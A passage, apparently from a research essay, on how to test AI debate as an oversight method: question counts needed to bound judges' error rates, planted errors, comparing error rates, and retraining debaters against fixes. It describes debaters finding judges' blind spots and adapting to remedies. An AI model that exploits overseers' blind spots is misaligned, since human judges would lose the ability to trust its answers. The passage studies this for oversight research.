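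The first 6,000 questions would take judges about 2,500 hours in total, at five minutes an answer. If the majority answer was right on all 3,000 debate questions, that would rule out error rates above 1 in 1,000 on such questions. Ruling out error rates above 1 in 4,096 would take about four times as many questions, which is expensive but possible. This method can't practically test for an error rate as low as one in a million.

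Comparing the error rates on the two sets of questions may be more informative than either rate alone. If judges erred on 0.1% of ordinary questions and 2% of debate questions, the debaters would have found the judges' blind spots. If all five judges gave the same wrong answers and repeated them a month later, more votes wouldn't help, and the researchers would need to change the protocol or the judges' tools. The researchers could use the judges' stated odds to check whether an answer at 10,000:1 deserved more trust than one at 100:1.

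The planted errors show whether judges stay alert when false steps are rare, and they give researchers enough false steps to study if the debaters have mostly learned to be honest. They can't replace the debaters' own errors, because a researcher who alters a line of a proof doesn't choose the change people are least likely to notice.

Researchers would then need to retrain the debaters with any improved tools or rules in place and repeat the test on new questions. A remedy that halves the error rate against the old debaters may reduce it much less against debaters that have adapted to the remedy.

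A judge who passes this test on proofs and programs may still fail on the questions for which people most want help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points to research tasks whose results people can't easily check, such as assessing whether an AI system is safe overall. On these tasks, human approval doesn't show that an answer is correct. Researchers could partly address this problem by having judges predict the results of experiments that someone has already run but not yet published. These predictions require loose, uncertain reasoning like that in a safety assessment, but researchers can check them against known results.
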